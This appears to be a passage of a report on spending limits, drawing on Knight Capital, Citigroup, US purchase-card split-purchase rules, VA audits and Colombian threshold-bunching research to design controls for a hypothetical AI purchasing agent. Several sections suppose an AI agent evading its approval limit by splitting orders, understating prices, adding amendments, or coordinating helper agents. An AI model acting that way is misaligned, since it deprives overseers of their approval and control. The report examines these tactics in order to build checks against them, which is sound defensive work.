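The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated the loss. Knight settled the case by agreeing to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders indefinitely if it had been used.

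In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The new code reused a yes-or-no flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on August 1, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. The server had 212 small customer orders to fill, and it kept sending child orders for them after they were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

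In about 45 minutes, Knight's router sent millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. It lost over $460 million on these positions, and the SEC fined it $12 million.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble began, staff tried removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router from the market.

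The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably have let them all through.

### Recorded limits and checked limits

The runaway trades accumulated in Knight's 33 Account, which held trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times as much. At the average pace of about $2.5 million a second, they would have passed the limit in the first second.

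Knight hadn't linked the account's limit to any automatic control on its orders, so exceeding the limit didn't stop the trading. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account on a monitoring screen soon after the market opened. But the screen only showed trades that had already taken place, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It sent no alerts and didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to know them.

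The $2 million limit was a recorded limit, a number that somebody could compare with the account afterward. With a checked limit, the system adds each new order to the total and sends the order only if the result is within the limit. Suppose Aldwick's finance staff receive a report every Friday on whether the laboratory agent has spent more than $3,000 in 30 days. The agent could order $50,000 of parts between Monday and Thursday. If the purchasing system instead calculates the total before each order, any order that would take the total over $3,000 goes to the manager first.

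A recorded limit works better for people, who usually know what it is. Knight's router had no access to the number at all.

Knight checked orders for errors before they reached the router, but the fault was in the router, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving it with those entering it. Aldwick would have the same problem if it approved an agent's request for one seal kit and a later program turned the request into an order for ten, so the last check has to examine the order that the supplier will receive.

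### What the Market Access Rule requires

On the morning of August 1, Knight was already violating Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) had introduced the rule for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system or give customers access to one. When it announced the Knight settlement, the SEC (2013) called it the first enforcement action under the rule.

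The text of the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* has five main requirements:

- **Limits on the total.** The broker sets a credit or capital threshold in advance for each customer and for itself. Its systems must reject any order that would take the total above the threshold.
- **Checks on each order.** The systems must also reject orders that exceed reasonable limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.
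- **Restricted access.** Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its trading systems. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.
- **Control.** The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may assign some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but not the financial limits.
- **Review.** The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

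The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" but sets no dollar amounts, so each broker has to choose its own thresholds and defend them.

When Knight reviewed its controls, its compliance staff listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the monitoring screen couldn't stop an order. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

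### Limits set too high

A connected limit is useless if it is set higher than any plausible mistake. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so an order for two months' normal trading would have passed. Merrill had set other limits as high as 25 million shares, and cut them to 50,000 after the investigation began. It paid $12.5 million, slightly more than Knight, although its errors had not threatened the firm.

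The same fault keeps recurring. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a broker that set one control at 500% of a stock's average daily volume and later reduced it to 30%. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* identifies the broker as TD Securities, which had absorbed an older firm, Cowen, and dates the failings from November 2021 to April 2026. Cowen had settled similar charges in 2023 and said it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but it didn't fix them. The fine was only $85,000, which may help explain why the problems continued.

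Brokers can also set limits without checking what their clients can afford. FX News Group's *Cboe imposes $75k fine on Global Execution Brokers* reports that the firm gave some clients credit thresholds that were unreasonably high for their finances. Global Relay's *SEC fines ATS operator over Market Access Rule, Reg ATS violations* describes a complaint that Liquidnet hadn't properly investigated its customers' creditworthiness.

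People are tempted to set high limits because nobody complains about a limit that never blocks an order. Aldwick could compare each limit with the agent's past orders. If the largest order in the past year was $420, a limit of $50,000 offers little protection.

### A limit that refilled itself

Equitec, a trading firm, checked its orders against a total limit but miscalculated how much of the limit remained. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Equitec Proprietary Markets, LLC* (2022) illustrates the error with a $100 million limit. A $100 million order would reduce the amount available to zero. Cancelling the order would correctly restore the $100 million, but so would executing it, so the firm could then place another. After two executed orders, it would hold $200 million of stock and still have the full $100 million available.

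Equitec argued that only pending orders created the risk the rule was meant to control. The SEC disagreed and upheld a $50,000 fine from the Cboe options exchange, because a firm can't limit its exposure without counting what it already holds. Some trades reduce exposure, such as selling shares the firm owns, but Equitec's system restored the full amount for every trade.

A purchasing system could easily make this mistake by counting only open purchase orders. Each delivery would then free up room under the limit, and an agent with a $3,000 limit could spend $3,000 again and again. Cancelling an order should restore the limit, but a delivered order should keep counting against it at least until the order falls outside the counting period.

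The SEC also requires brokers to count an order toward their limits when they send it, not when the trade goes through, because exposure can build up very quickly. For Aldwick, this means counting a purchase toward the agent's limit when the agent orders it, since the invoice may not arrive for weeks.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A British case shows the risk of setting strict limits on each item but only a weak one on the total. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating a set of 349 orders worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Citigroup had a hard cap of $2 billion on each order but none on the set as a whole, although its New York desk had had such a cap since 2013.

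The hard caps on individual orders, including one on the number of shares, blocked 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion in total. The other 291 were each within the caps but together came to $196 billion. The trader had not split anything on purpose, but the effect was the same as threshold splitting.

Citigroup had a warning for any set above $100 million, but the trader could override it. It appeared in a pop-up with 711 messages, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The warning didn't show the set's value because a data feed was down. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden, then clicked "OK" on a final screen showing a total of about $196 billion.

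Later controls suspended most of the remaining orders, and the trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). The limits that worked still made a large difference, since less than 1% of the mistaken $444 billion was sold.

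One of the later controls suspended an order when a share's price moved too far. It would have stopped more if Citigroup hadn't raised the trigger from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020. Nobody reviewed the higher trigger for two years. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists a related failure in its *Market Access Rule*, where firms raise a limit temporarily without ensuring that it returns to its old value. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released a held order and that a supervisor review their reasons.

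These cases show that an automatic limit can still have the wrong amount, the wrong total or an override that people click without reading. Because they come from regulators looking for violations, they can't be used to estimate how often limits fail.

### How far purchasing resembles trading

The Market Access Rule relies on conditions that companies often lack when they buy goods, such as a current market price. Software can reject an order to buy a share at twice its market price, but it can't check an order for a custom measuring station this way. Aldwick can compare the price of a seal kit with the last price it paid, but for a new service it may have only the supplier's quote.

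Trades also reach an exchange by relatively few routes. A broker's orders go through the broker's own access, so the broker knows where to put the checks. Even so, FINRA finds firms that run several separate control systems without considering their combined result. Aldwick's agent might commit the company through a purchase order, a card, a wallet, a signed mandate, an email accepting a quote or a click on a website's terms. The last two may not lead to a payment for weeks. Aldwick would first have to remove the routes the agent doesn't need, then check commitments made through all the remaining routes against the same total.

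In other ways, purchasing is easier to control. Most purchases can wait an hour for a manager's approval, while a trade may no longer be worth making by then. A supplier may agree to cancel an order before shipping it. But a mistaken purchase that gets through can lose a larger share of the money spent. Knight was able to sell its unwanted shares and lost about 7% of their value, whereas Aldwick may find no buyer for its custom equipment.

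| Part of the rule | A version for Aldwick | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Total checked before each order | One running total for all of the agent's purchases | Well, once every route uses it |
| Price check | Hold an order that costs much more than the last one | Well for repeat purchases, poorly for custom work |
| Size check | Hold an order for far more than the laboratory normally uses | Well for supplies, poorly for new equipment |
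| Duplicate check | Hold a second order for the same item within a few days | Well, though some repeat orders are genuine |
| Direct and exclusive control | Aldwick sets the limits, and neither the agent nor a supplier can change them | Almost unchanged |
| Yearly review and certification | Test the limits every year and whenever the agent or its tools change | The review carries over, but a small company hardly needs the certificate |

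The certificate makes more sense for brokers than for a company like Aldwick because brokers' mistakes hurt other people. Knight's orders made up over half the trading in 37 stocks and moved their prices by more than 10%. If Aldwick buys too many seal kits, Aldwick bears most of the harm.

Purchasing systems could also use parent orders. Brokers routinely split a large parent order into child orders, which is safe as long as the software counts every child order against the parent. Knight's router failed because it had stopped doing so. A purchasing system usually has only separate requests, with no parent order to count them against. Aldwick could create one by recording the requirement for three measuring stations, at a total of $24,000, and counting each order against it. The director would then see the full cost before the first order went out, and the system would refuse a fourth station.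 This still depends on somebody entering the whole requirement honestly.

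## The ban on split purchases with US government cards

A company that applies its spending limits to the whole requirement needs to decide what counts as one requirement. The US government has a working definition because it lets many thousands of employees buy with payment cards and has to enforce its ban on split purchases.

### The cards and their two limits

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes the cards as a low-cost way for agencies to buy directly from vendors. About 13,600 employees of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a card in 2018. They made 7.1 million transactions worth $4.6 billion that year, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees.

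Each cardholder has a single purchase limit, which caps the size of one purchase. The government also has a general micro-purchase threshold. Below it, a cardholder can buy from one supplier without asking others for quotes if the price seems reasonable. Larger purchases normally go to a contracting office, which seeks competing quotes.

The micro-purchase threshold rose from $10,000 to $15,000 on October 1, 2025, under a final rule in the Federal Register (2025). The government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* also lists exceptions, with thresholds of $25,000 for certain purchases inside the United States and $40,000 for certain purchases abroad. The threshold may rise again because a May 2026 draft of the annual defense bill would increase the statutory figure from $10,000 to $25,000, according to Textiles and Trade's *Chairman's Mark of NDAA FY 2027* (2026).

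At Aldwick, an order above the manager's limit goes to a director, who may approve it unchanged. Above the federal threshold, suppliers usually have to compete, so splitting an order to stay below it can cost the government money even when everyone agrees the purchase is needed. Audacy's *VA Reportedly Spent Up to $920 Million in ‘Illegal, Improper’ Spending* describes a VA manager in Dallas whose split purchases led the department to overpay by $37,000.

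### The rule's new number

The ban is part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. It used to be at FAR 13.003(c)(2), and many documents still cite that number. The government began rewriting the whole regulation in 2025. In the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, the ban for commercial products and services is at FAR 12.001(d), which bars agencies from dividing requirements "merely to permit use of a specific procedure". The rules for micro-purchases are in subpart 12.4.

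The new text is in use but not final. Nearly all federal agencies have adopted it through deviations (formal departures from the old regulation), according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The government formally proposed the new Parts 12 and 13 on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19, but gave no date for a final rule.

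The rewriting also made the ban less clear. FAR 12.001(d) covers thresholds "identified in this subpart", but the micro-purchase rules are in a different subpart. The matching rule for noncommercial goods, in *FAR Overhaul*'s Part 13, mentions only a higher threshold. A cardholder might argue that neither rule applies to small card purchases, but the argument would probably fail. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Defense Department's training university for buyers, lists splitting among the things a micro-purchaser may not do. The U.S. Army's *Use of the Government commercial purchase card* separately forbids cardholders to split requirements merely to avoid the rules that apply above the micro-purchase threshold.

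### The Army's definition and examples

The Army's *Split Purchases* defines a split purchase as "the intentional breaking down of a known requirement" to stay within a cardholder's limit or the micro-purchase threshold, and so avoid competition or another purchasing method. The requirement is "the total quantity and price known at the time of purchase".

It gives five examples. The cases on the right are illustrations for a cardholder with a $15,000 limit.

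| The Army's example | A case |
|---|---|
| One cardholder buys several times from one merchant on the same day | She needs $16,000 of chairs and places two $8,000 orders |
| One cardholder buys the same or similar items from several merchants on the same day | She needs two $8,000 microscopes and buys one from each of two shops |
| One cardholder buys similar items over a period | She needs laptops for four new employees and places one $5,000 order a week |
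| Several cardholders under one supervisor buy the same or similar items within a short time | She and a colleague each buy one of the two microscopes |
| A service costs less than the limit each month, but its known yearly total is above it | She pays $1,500 a month for a year of cleaning, or $18,000 in all |

In each case the buyers knew the total, and it exceeded the limit. The period in the third example has no maximum length, so a split purchase can span several months, and a 30-day total would miss it.

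The Army also gives an example of two orders that are not a split purchase, though they may look like one. On Monday a cardholder receives a request for $6,000 of goods, obtains funding and approval, and places the order. On Wednesday the same customer requests another $5,000 of goods from the same vendor, and the cardholder places a second order. The orders total $11,000, but they are separate requirements because the cardholder didn't know about the second request when he placed the first order.

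If both requests had arrived on Monday, the same two orders would have been a split purchase under the $10,000 threshold that then applied. The card statement would be identical in both cases, so an auditor has to find out when the second request arrived. The threshold is now $15,000, so the example matters only to cardholders with lower limits of their own. With orders of $9,000 and $7,000, it would work under the current threshold.

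One weakness of the Army's test is that it looks at what the cardholder knew, not what the customer knew. If the customer knew on Monday that she would need all $11,000 of goods but mentioned only $6,000, the cardholder did nothing wrong, and the purchase still avoided the threshold.

The requirement also depends on how the cardholder organizes his work. Each purchase is its own requirement if he buys as requests arrive, but if he collects requests and buys once a day, the requirement is everything he received that day. This is fair to employees, because they have to combine only what they could have combined. But a cardholder who never waits has fewer purchases to add up.

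### What the audits found

Most federal agencies have an inspector general, an independent office that audits them. The VA's, known as VA OIG, has investigated split purchases repeatedly.

VA OIG's New Jersey audit followed a criminal investigation of card abuse in the engineering department of the local VA health system. VA OIG wanted to know whether other departments were splitting purchases too. It reviewed 76 transactions and found that 64 were splits, made by 19 cardholders in six departments. From this sample, it estimated that staff had made about 4,750 split purchases, worth $8.9 million, in a year and a half. It attributed the splitting to disregard for the controls and to managers who held nobody accountable.

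Other audits found fewer split purchases. FEDweek reports that an audit at a VA medical center found 37 in a sample of 130 purchases, and the Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Veterans Affairs employees misused government purchasing cards, IG finds* reports that another found 35 out of 139.

| VA location | Purchases sampled | Splits found | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 76 | 64 | 84% |
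| Medical center reported by FEDweek | 130 | 37 | 28% |
| South Carolina | 139 | 35 | 25% |

These percentages are much too high to describe card purchases in general. At the medical center in the second row, the auditors projected that only about 100 of 5,100 purchases, or 2%, were improper. The sample must have contained a far higher share of suspicious purchases than the program as a whole. Auditors often choose samples this way to find problems. NARA OIG (2025), the inspector general of the National Archives, picked 49 high-risk transactions out of 11,153 to test.

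Some cardholders placed two orders so close together that they almost certainly knew they would need the second when they placed the first. In South Carolina, a cardholder bought $2,800 of keys and, seven minutes later, $2,683 of locks from the same vendor. At the medical center, where the limit on supplies was $3,000, a cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and placed a second order 22 minutes later.

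Today each of these cardholders could probably make the purchase in one transaction, because the threshold is five times as high. A higher threshold removes the reason for many small splits, but it also exempts more purchases from competition. Raising the threshold didn't end splitting. When it was $10,000, one inspector general's data search found about 226,000 potential split purchases involving more than $560 million, according to FEDweek.

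### Searching for splits

That search compared purchase dates, merchant names, card numbers and amounts. Matching the card, merchant and day is cheap and works well for the Army's first example. The other four examples involve different merchants, days or cards, so auditors need other searches to find them, and each search also turns up innocent purchases:

| What the auditor looks for | An innocent explanation |
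|---|---|
| One card, one merchant, one day | The second request arrived after lunch |
| One card, similar items, different merchants | The cardholder was spreading business among suppliers |
| Similar items over several weeks | Equipment broke at different times |
| Similar items on the cards of people with the same supervisor | Two colleagues had separate needs |
| The same payment every month | The yearly total is below the limit |

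The second explanation has a basis in the FAR, which requires buyers to distribute micro-purchases "equitably among qualified suppliers" where practicable. Searching for similar items is also harder than matching merchants, because a card charge may not show what the employee bought and the auditor may need the invoices. A search limited to identical amounts would be too narrow, and would have missed the locks and keys.

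None of these audits reports how often a flagged purchase turns out not to be a split. The nearest figure is from New Jersey, where 12 of the 76 reviewed transactions (16%) weren't found to be splits. At that rate, about 36,000 of the 226,000 potential splits would not be actual splits. The true number is probably higher, because the New Jersey auditors were looking at an organization with a known problem. Many flagged purchases are never reviewed. Prince George's County Council's *Performance Audit Office of Procurement Purchasing Card Program* (2025), a local audit in Maryland, reviewed 13 of 123 possible splits.

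VA OIG's *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards* (2017) found no improper splitting in a regional VA network's purchases of restroom supplies under a contract. But after the contract expired, staff kept buying the supplies with their cards and split some of the purchases. The officials who approved them saw the same routine purchases as in earlier years and didn't question them.

Poor records make it harder to clear a cardholder of splitting a purchase. If nobody kept the request, an auditor can't easily establish whether the cardholder knew on Monday about Wednesday's order. *Short Take*, the law firm Jackson Kelly's summary of an audit at another federal agency, the General Services Administration, reports that 23 of 35 randomly chosen transactions lacked required documents, though staff later produced them for six.

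### What an AI agent knew

An AI agent can leave much better evidence of a split purchase than a human cardholder. Suppose Aldwick's laboratory manager asks an agent for three measuring stations, and it places three $8,000 orders on different days. If Aldwick has kept the request, the auditor can see that the agent was asked for all three stations, $24,000 in total, before it placed the first order, without inferring it from the timing of the orders.

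Aldwick should store these records where the agent can't edit them. They should include the original request and whatever files the agent read, not only its written plan. A plan may mention one station when the request mentioned three. (Whether agents split purchases when they have a reason to is a separate question, which researchers can test.)

It's less clear whether an agent knows what is in a document it can access but hasn't opened. Aldwick's maintenance schedule might show that twelve pumps need new seals this quarter, while the agent has been asked to buy only one seal kit. Under the Army's test, that kit would probably count as the whole requirement. That seems right for deciding whether somebody split a purchase, although Aldwick would save time and perhaps money if the agent checked the schedule first.

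A task that arrives in parts is a harder problem. If the manager asks for one station on Monday, another on Tuesday and a third on Wednesday, the agent has three genuine requirements, like the Army's cardholder, even though the manager had only one. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks may not notice that the requests are related. Aldwick should therefore apply the test to the person who gives the task as well as to the agent. On the request form, Aldwick could ask the manager how many more of the item she expects to need this year. She could still lie, but Aldwick would have her answer in writing.

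Several agents can also split a purchase among themselves, like the Army's cardholders. If a lead agent has three helpers buy one station each, each helper has information about only its own $8,000 purchase, and only the lead agent has information about the full $24,000. Aldwick should add up purchases by all agents with the same owner or project. It should also limit how many agents one person supervises. The inspector general who flagged the 226,000 potential splits also found too many cardholders for each approving official.

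An agent's speed weakens the Army's rule about combining requests. The agent can place an order seconds after a request arrives, so it may never have two requests waiting, and each purchase becomes a separate requirement. For routine supplies, Aldwick could hold the agent's orders until the end of the day and compare their total with the limit. The delay would rarely matter, and the agent might get a better price for a larger order.

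### Whether a split has to be intentional

The Army's definition requires intention, and the word "merely" in the FAR also suggests that the buyer's purpose matters. But auditors don't always look for a wish to evade the rules. In the restroom supplies case, VA OIG (2017) found split purchases even though the cardholders didn't clearly understand what a split purchase was. They had placed separate orders deliberately, but may not have seen anything wrong with that.

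The best reason to require intention is that the penalties can be serious. A purchase that a cardholder had no authority to make is an unauthorized commitment, which an official with enough authority can approve afterward. If the VA decides not to approve it, it may try to collect the money from the cardholder, according to VA OIG (2015). Few employees would accept a card if they might have to pay for an honest mistake about two related requests.

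The opposing argument is that the harm doesn't depend on the buyer's motives. Aldwick's director misses the $24,000 purchase whether the buyer was dishonest, confused or in a hurry. A buyer can also easily deny intent, and an AI agent's intent may be impossible to establish.

A company can consider intent when assigning blame without having to establish it before stopping an order. Aldwick's purchasing system could hold any order that exceeds the limit when added to recent related orders, and the director could release it if the second need was new. This would delay some innocent purchases, but nobody would have to accuse the buyer. If the records show that an agent had information about all three stations and still ordered them separately, Aldwick should reduce its authority until someone has fixed the cause, even if nobody can tell whether the split was meant to avoid the director's approval.

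## Buyers who stay just below the line: procurement thresholds in Colombia

Audits of suspicious card purchases can prove that buyers avoid thresholds, but they can't show how often, because they cover only purchases that already looked suspicious. Economists instead look at every purchase a government makes. If a threshold had no effect on buyers, purchases worth 99% of it would be about as common as purchases worth 101%. When there are more transactions just below a threshold than a smooth distribution would give, economists call it bunching.

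In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) found a great deal of bunching just below procurement thresholds in Colombian public purchasing. Officials splitting purchases to stay under the thresholds explained little of the excess.

### Thresholds that move every January

A Colombian public body estimates the cost of a purchase before it invites bids, and the estimate helps determine which procedure it follows. For purchases up to the small-purchase threshold, the body publishes a five-day invitation and takes the lowest price. Most purchases above that threshold need a more demanding competition. Above the tender threshold, which is ten times the small-purchase threshold, the default is an open tender with a public hearing and longer deadlines.

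Each body's thresholds depend on which of five bands its annual budget falls into. The tender threshold ranges from 280 to 1,000 times the monthly minimum wage. The government resets the minimum wage every January, which has raised the thresholds by 3.5% to 23% a year. For bodies with the smallest budgets, the small-purchase threshold was 36.4 million pesos (about $9,000) in 2024 and 39.9 million in 2025.

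People like round numbers, which often makes bunching hard to interpret, and these changes help with that. An official who budgets 40 million pesos for furniture may not be thinking about any threshold. If the threshold were always 40 million, a researcher couldn't easily tell this habit from evasion. Because Colombia's thresholds change, a cluster of purchases that moves with them is probably caused by them.

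### Counting the excess

The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide each purchase's estimated value by the threshold for that body in that year, and call the result z. A purchase of 36 million pesos under a threshold of 36.4 million has a z of 0.989.
2. Sort the purchases with z between 0.5 and 1.5 into bins 1% wide, and count the purchases in each bin.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins from 5% below the threshold to 4% above it. Extend the curve across that gap to estimate how many purchases each bin would hold if there were no threshold.
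4. For each of the five bins just below the threshold, subtract the curve's estimate from the actual count. The sum of the differences is the excess, B.

As a formula:

B = Σ (n_j − ĉ_j), for all bins j with 0.95 < z_j ≤ 1

Here n_j is the number of purchases in bin j, and ĉ_j is the number the smooth curve predicts. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Value as a share of the threshold | Purchases counted | Smooth estimate | Excess |
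|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 96% | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 96% to 97% | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 97% to 98% | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 98% to 99% | 220 | 100 | 120 |
| 99% to 100% | 900 | 100 | 800 |
| Total | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The excess is 1,000 purchases, or two-thirds of those just below the threshold. To compare thresholds, researchers divide the excess by the average smooth estimate for one bin and call the ratio b. Here b is 10. The method can't identify which purchases make up the excess, so it is no basis for accusing a particular buyer.

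In the Colombian data for 2015 to 2026, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found an excess of 49,631 purchases just below the small-purchase threshold, or 86% of all purchases within five percent below it. Below the tender threshold, the excess was 3,157 purchases, or 63%. The value of b was 30.8 at the small-purchase threshold and 8.4 at the tender threshold.

About a quarter of the excess small purchases had an estimated value exactly equal to the threshold, which the law allows. Without them, the excess is still 37,070. The small-purchase excess ranged from 42,447 to 58,917 across 80 combinations of curve shape and gap width.

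### Ruling out round numbers

To test the method, the researchers deliberately misplaced the thresholds by calculating them from the previous year's minimum wage, and the excess disappeared at both (b was −1.3 and −0.6). Public bodies bunched at the small-purchase threshold for their own budget band, where b averaged 32.4, but not at the thresholds for other bands, where it averaged −0.9. Leaving out every estimate that was an exact multiple of a million pesos barely changed the results.

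Consulting contracts provide another check. Above the small-purchase threshold, Colombian bodies award them by merit contest whatever their value, so an official gains nothing by keeping one below the tender threshold. The estimated excess of consulting contracts just below the tender threshold was −15, with a standard error of 17, which is consistent with no bunching.

Some other purchases that the thresholds don't affect did show a small excess, mostly at the exact threshold amount. Officials may use the threshold as a convenient budget figure. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that this habit accounts for about a tenth of the bunching.

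A more serious weakness is that 93% of the sample relies on thresholds that the public bodies themselves declared. In the small group whose thresholds came only from budget records, b at the small-purchase threshold was 19.0, which is still a lot of bunching but considerably less than in the full sample.

### Fewer bidders and later additions

The researchers had to separate the excess purchases from ordinary ones of the same size to find out what happens to the excess. Suppose the 1,500 purchases in the invented example attracted an average of 4 bidders, and the 500 ordinary ones attracted an estimated average of 5, based on purchases a little further below the threshold. The ordinary purchases then account for 2,500 of the 6,000 bids, and the 1,000 excess purchases account for the other 3,500, or 3.5 each.

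By this method, purchases bunched below the tender threshold attracted an average of 3.52 bidders, compared with 6.97 for purchases just above it. Buyers paid an average of 4.6% less than the estimated value for the bunched purchases, compared with 8.7% less for those above the threshold. The difference was worth an estimated 84 billion pesos over the period, or roughly $20 million.

An open tender might not have doubled the number of bidders for these purchases, because officials chose which ones to keep below the threshold and may have chosen ones that few suppliers wanted. But the bunched purchases had about as many bidders as ordinary purchases of the same value, so the simpler procedure probably explains much of the difference. At the small-purchase threshold, the number of bidders was nearly the same on both sides. The main difference there was that 28.7% of bunched purchases went to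 a supplier that the body used regularly, compared with 19.3% of purchases just above the threshold.

A contract awarded below a threshold can still end up above it. Colombian law lets a public body raise a contract's value by up to 50% after awarding it, and 46.2% of the contracts bunched below the tender threshold ended above it. An official could award a contract for 360 million pesos under a threshold of 364 million, then add 40 million of work without holding an open tender.

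Additions are also common in contracts just above the threshold, so an addition alone is weak evidence of evasion. About 49% of the bunched contracts grew after award, compared with 44% of those just above the threshold, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap is clearer at the legal maximum, which 16.2% of the bunched contracts reached, compared with 10.9% of the others.

### Low estimates and split orders

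Two Spanish cases reported by Civio, a news organization that investigates public spending, show different ways of staying under a limit (*Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law*, 2020). A yearly contract to operate the ornamental fountains at La Granja de San Ildefonso cost €17,999.99 in both 2017 and 2018, then €14,900 after the limit for awarding such contracts without a tender fell. At the Zaragoza Air Base, staff had €49,000 to spend on goods for renovating the kitchens and divided the purchase into smaller contracts that they could award directly.

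*Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) gives the example of a Colombian official who expects a purchase to cost $7,250 when the threshold is $7,112. The official could estimate the cost at $6,900, which economists call contract shifting, or make two purchases of $4,000 each, which they call contract splitting. The paper notes that Colombian law forbids splitting but not shifting. A lower estimate may save money if the official decides to buy less. It is misleading only if the public body still needs the larger purchase and pays for the rest later.

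Shifting moves a purchase from just above the threshold to just below it, so the shortage above should be about as large as the excess below. Splitting turns one large purchase into several small ones, so the excess can be larger than the shortage. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño measured the shortage between each threshold and 1.5 times its value. It was 80% of the excess at the tender threshold but only 31% at the small-purchase threshold. Modest reductions in estimates could therefore explain most of the bunching at the tender threshold but less than a third at the small-purchase threshold.

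They then tested whether splitting explained the rest. For each small purchase, they looked for a related one that met three conditions:

- The same public body made it.
- It was in the same product family, a standard category for similar goods or services.
- The body published it within 45 days of the first.

Purchases just below the threshold were no more likely to have a related purchase than those far below it (the difference was −0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4). If splitting caused the bunching, they should have been more likely to have one. They were slightly more likely to have a related purchase from the same supplier, by 0.6 points on a base of 2.0%, and this difference is unlikely to be chance. But 0.6% of the roughly 58,000 purchases in the last five percent below the threshold is only about 350 purchases.

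The researchers couldn't learn much from adding the related purchases together, because a purchase worth 98% of the threshold will exceed it when combined with almost any other order, even an innocent one.

The test also misses parts of a split purchase that officials buy more than 45 days apart, through different bodies or under different product categories. And splitting a purchase doesn't always produce bunching just below the threshold. If Aldwick's laboratory manager orders three measuring stations separately at $8,000 each, every order is at 80% of her $10,000 limit. In a study like this, her orders would fall outside the last five percent below the limit and might be included in the comparison group. The Colombian result therefore shows that splitting explains little of the excess just below the threshold, but not that officials rarely split purchases.

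Ivars and Olave Cruz used a narrower definition of splitting in their study of national bodies from 2018 to 2024. They counted contracts as split if the same buyer offered them within seven days, for the same type of purchase, with similar durations and values within 30% of each other. An official could evade this test by varying the amounts or waiting longer, as they acknowledge. They concluded that shifting was the main method at the small-purchase threshold, but that splitting seemed more important at the tender threshold.

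The two studies disagree about how much of the small-purchase bunching is due to shifting. Ivars and Olave Cruz found a shortage above the threshold almost as large as the excess below it, whereas the newer study found a shortage only 44% as large as the excess for national bodies. Nobody has yet reconciled the results.

Officials may also use the small-purchase procedure for purchases they would otherwise have made another way. Colombia bans most direct contracts, which are awarded without competition, for about four months before a presidential election. During these bans, direct contracts fell by 95% and small purchases rose by 18%. Officials also rushed to sign direct contracts in the two weeks before the bans began, when these contracts were more than three times as common as in years without an election.

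### Why adding up orders isn't enough

A company that looks only for split orders would miss low estimates and later additions, because each involves a single order. Aldwick needs different checks for them:

| How a purchase stays below the manager's $10,000 limit | What the records show | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders three $8,000 stations separately | Several related orders | Add related orders together |
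| The agent enters a $10,400 station as $9,900 | One order and a larger invoice | Take the price from the supplier's quote, and get the director's approval if it rises above $10,000 |
| The agent orders a $9,900 station and later adds $2,500 of accessories | One order and an amendment | Recalculate the total before accepting any amendment |

An AI agent could underestimate a price by mistake, perhaps by leaving out shipping or installation, and this would affect approval in the same way as deliberately lowering the figure. If the purchasing system uses the agent's estimate to decide who must approve the order, the agent in effect chooses its approver. Aldwick should use the supplier's full quote instead, and check the price again before the order becomes binding.

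Many companies let staff pay an invoice that is slightly higher than the order, so that small differences don't delay payment. That allowance shouldn't apply to amendments, because a 10% tolerance on a $9,900 order would let an agent add $990 of goods and take the total to $10,890 without the director's approval.

### A different answer in Chile

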